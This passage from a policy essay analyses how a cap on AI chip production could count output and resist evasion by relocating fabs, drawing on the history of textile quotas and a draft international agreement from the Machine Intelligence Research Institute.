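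Koopmanschap and Barten did not test this conclusion by trying to find a hidden fab, but the small number of toolmakers and the publicity around real fabs support it. The conclusion has little bearing on a chipmaker that relocates openly, though. They assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which would matter most if a state openly welcomed a new fab.

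Whether governments could monitor fabs is separate from whether they should cap production. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants limits because it thinks superintelligence could kill everyone, but a reader can reject that view and still accept that fabs are hard to hide. Most of these judgements do come from people who worry about catastrophic AI risk. The institute's staff wrote or co-wrote at least five of the works discussed here, and Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory. The concentration of suppliers is a fact regardless of their views. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

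### Four rules tested against the textile record

The four rules below use the earlier hypothetical cap of ten million H100-equivalents a year. State A has an allocation of five million and State C has two million. State B has three million but uses only two million. State D has no allocation.

#### Count output where the wafer is made

This rule stops A's chipmakers from using B's spare million by sending chips there for packaging, but they can still build a whole fab in B or D. The rule may even encourage a full move, as a fabric rule did with jeans production in Lesotho. If D is outside the agreement, the rule correctly assigns its chips to D but does not limit them.

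The United States could change its sweater rule alone because it controlled its own border. A production cap requires more cooperation, since the states with fabs must open their production records to inspectors. They should also agree on the rule before dividing the total. Changing it afterwards could reduce the value of a state's allocation, as happened to Hong Kong's sweater quota, and that state would want compensation.

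#### Keep a fixed total, with no automatic allowance for newcomers

Suppose D joins after a fab there has begun making 500,000 units a year. Under American textile practice, D might receive a quota of 600,000, because negotiators often started 20% above recent shipments. A, B and C would keep their allocations, so the permitted total would rise from 10 million to 10.6 million. If the total were fixed, D could produce only what the others gave up.

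The rule stops new hosts from raising the ceiling, but a chipmaker can still build a fab in B and use B's spare million. Output in a state that refuses to join also doesn't count toward the total.

Withholding allowances from newcomers would work only if established producers also faced a ceiling. In the US Treasury's figures for 1980–85, newcomers accounted for only 3% of the growth in textile imports, far less than countries that already had agreements did. A chip cap could fail in the same way if it excluded new producers but left existing ones room to grow.

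Every major producer would have to accept the ceiling, and Taiwan and South Korea would give up the most potential sales. Under the institute's draft, the United States and China could set the total alone, but they would depend on other governments to enforce it. When Congress passed a bill to impose global textile quotas in 1988, Europe threatened to retaliate and the president vetoed it.

#### License machines only up to a state's allocation

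Suppose, for simplicity, that one EUV machine can support 100,000 H100-equivalents a year. B would be allowed 30 machines for its three million units, and D would get none. This limit on machines could stop a fab in D before it made any chips, even if D had not joined the agreement. Textile officials had no comparable power, though Japan used a similar power against Hong Kong's radio factories in 1962.

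The institute's draft provides a mechanism for this, but its council would judge the risk of withdrawal or diversion. Negotiators would have to add a comparison of a state's machines with its allocation.

They would also have to deal with machines that can make more than one type of chip. If B bought another 30 for phone processors, it could later switch them to AI chips. The institute's draft lets members freely trade machines used to make other advanced chips, so the annex would need a rule for classifying machines that can make both kinds. Output per machine can also rise as yields improve. So although licences make it harder to exceed an allocation, inspectors still have to check what each fab produces.

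The rule depends above all on the Netherlands, where ASML is based, and on the home governments of other essential toolmakers. It is the best of the four rules for stopping a new fab in an unwilling state because it does not need the host country's consent.

#### Charge a relocated fab to its parent company's home state

Under this rule, TSMC's output in Arizona would count against Taiwan's allocation, so the company could not avoid Taiwan's limit by moving production there. In textiles, the rule would have covered Hong Kong companies' branch plants in Mauritius and Nien Hsing's factories in Lesotho. It would not have covered Desh, because Daewoo owned no shares in it, or the local firms in Nepal that seem to have taken most of the orders that left India. It also would not have covered Samsung, a rival that grew while Japanese chipmakers held back.

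A chipmaker could copy Daewoo by training a local company and charging it fees. A rule that counts fabs by who operates them would be harder to avoid than one that counts them by who owns shares. TSMC, for example, has insisted on operating any factory involved in its possible cooperation with Terafab.

Taiwan would have strong reasons to refuse this rule, since fabs in the United States would use up its allowance and it would need American help to control their output. The United States would have less reason to object, because it would gain factories without using its own allowance. Harack and colleagues discuss a partial parallel for finished chips, in which a state takes public responsibility for a chip wherever it is and lets others verify the state's claims about the chip. That would be harder to do for a fab, because the host country would have its own interest in keeping the fab busy.

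#### How the rules fit together

Counting output in wafers, fixing the total and licensing machines are most useful together. If all the main producing countries adopted these rules, moving production from Taiwan to Arizona could use up unused American allocation but could not lawfully raise world output above the total. Counting a fab's output against the quota of its parent company's home state would then add little and might lose Taiwan's support. That rule would be more useful if the agreement limited only some states, although rival companies based outside those states could still expand.

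### States outside the agreement

A garment factory in a country without a quota made money because it could sell to the restricted market. The institute's draft would largely close that market to an outside fab. Its inspectorate would have to approve every transfer of AI chips involving a member state, and any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared facility. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, also suggests banning imports of AI services from states outside the agreement. This would keep an outside company from using its chips at home and selling the results to customers in member states.

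These measures would remove much of the commercial reason to build in D, but they would not deter a government that wanted chips for its own military. Under the draft, member states would deny that government chipmaking machines and could respond with sanctions or, in extreme cases, by disabling or seizing hardware. Nobody imposed such penalties on Bangladesh for making shirts, and they would carry a much greater risk of conflict.

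The team argues that no outside country could realistically make the most advanced AI hardware if the United States, China and their close allies all joined. Much depends on whether China joins, because it is already trying to build every part of the supply chain itself. If it stayed out, it would still have working fabs, and denying it new machines would slow the growth of its chip production without stopping it.

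### Machines already delivered

Licences for new machines do not affect those already in use. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has processed tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips. An automated bridge carries wafers between two of SMIC's fabs, so they work almost as a single plant. US rules treat them as separate sites and list only one as restricted. A cap that counted output building by building could miss work done in a connected one.

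States would therefore need to declare existing machines as well as license new ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) considers an agreement that would require states to report the location of AI chips and the machines that make them. Inspectors could then base each fab's limit on its whole production line.

A declaration would not stop a state from leaving the agreement and keeping its machines. The institute's draft gives a departing state twelve months to help neutralise its large chip clusters and other assets that could help it build superintelligence. This depends on cooperation from a government that has already decided to leave, so limiting machines in advance is safer than trying to recover them.

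### Redesigned chips

Clothing exporters escaped some quotas by using ramie, a fibre the MFA did not cover. A chipmaker might similarly evade a cap by selling a powerful processor as a gaming or general-purpose chip. Inspectors can currently recognise AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that designs will change and that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

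Their definition also covers hardware that users can effectively repurpose for AI, and they regulate clusters by total computing power, whatever the chips are called. The total-power rule works better in a data centre than in a factory, where inspectors must decide whether each chip counts before it is part of a cluster. A production cap could count all chips above a certain computing power, but it would also restrict some chips not intended for AI.

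Negotiators took until 1986 to bring ramie under the MFA. Under the institute's draft, the inspectorate could propose new technical definitions without renegotiating the whole agreement, though either the United States or China could veto them. This could close a gap much faster, unless one of the two countries wanted to protect a manufacturer that benefited from it.

### Late developers

A fixed total favours the states that already have fabs. An old division of quotas can also fit later conditions badly. In 2004, for example, Taiwan had unused textile quota for trousers, while India had almost filled its own. Machine licences could make the problem worse for chips, because a late developer would need permission from two countries that already have large chip industries.

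The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft agreement offers poorer countries technical and financial help and access to members' computing clusters. This would let them use AI but not build a chip industry. They could fairly object to that, even if few of them could build an advanced fab soon.

Negotiators could make room for new producers without raising the total. If A, B and C each gave up 5% of their allocation, they would create a reserve of 500,000 H100-equivalents. Letting states trade allocations would also help, though a poor country might be unable to afford them. The MFA gave small exporters faster quota growth without cutting large exporters' quotas, so its combined limits rose. Under a fixed chip total, existing producers would have to give up part of their allocations, or late developers would have more reason to stay outside the agreement.
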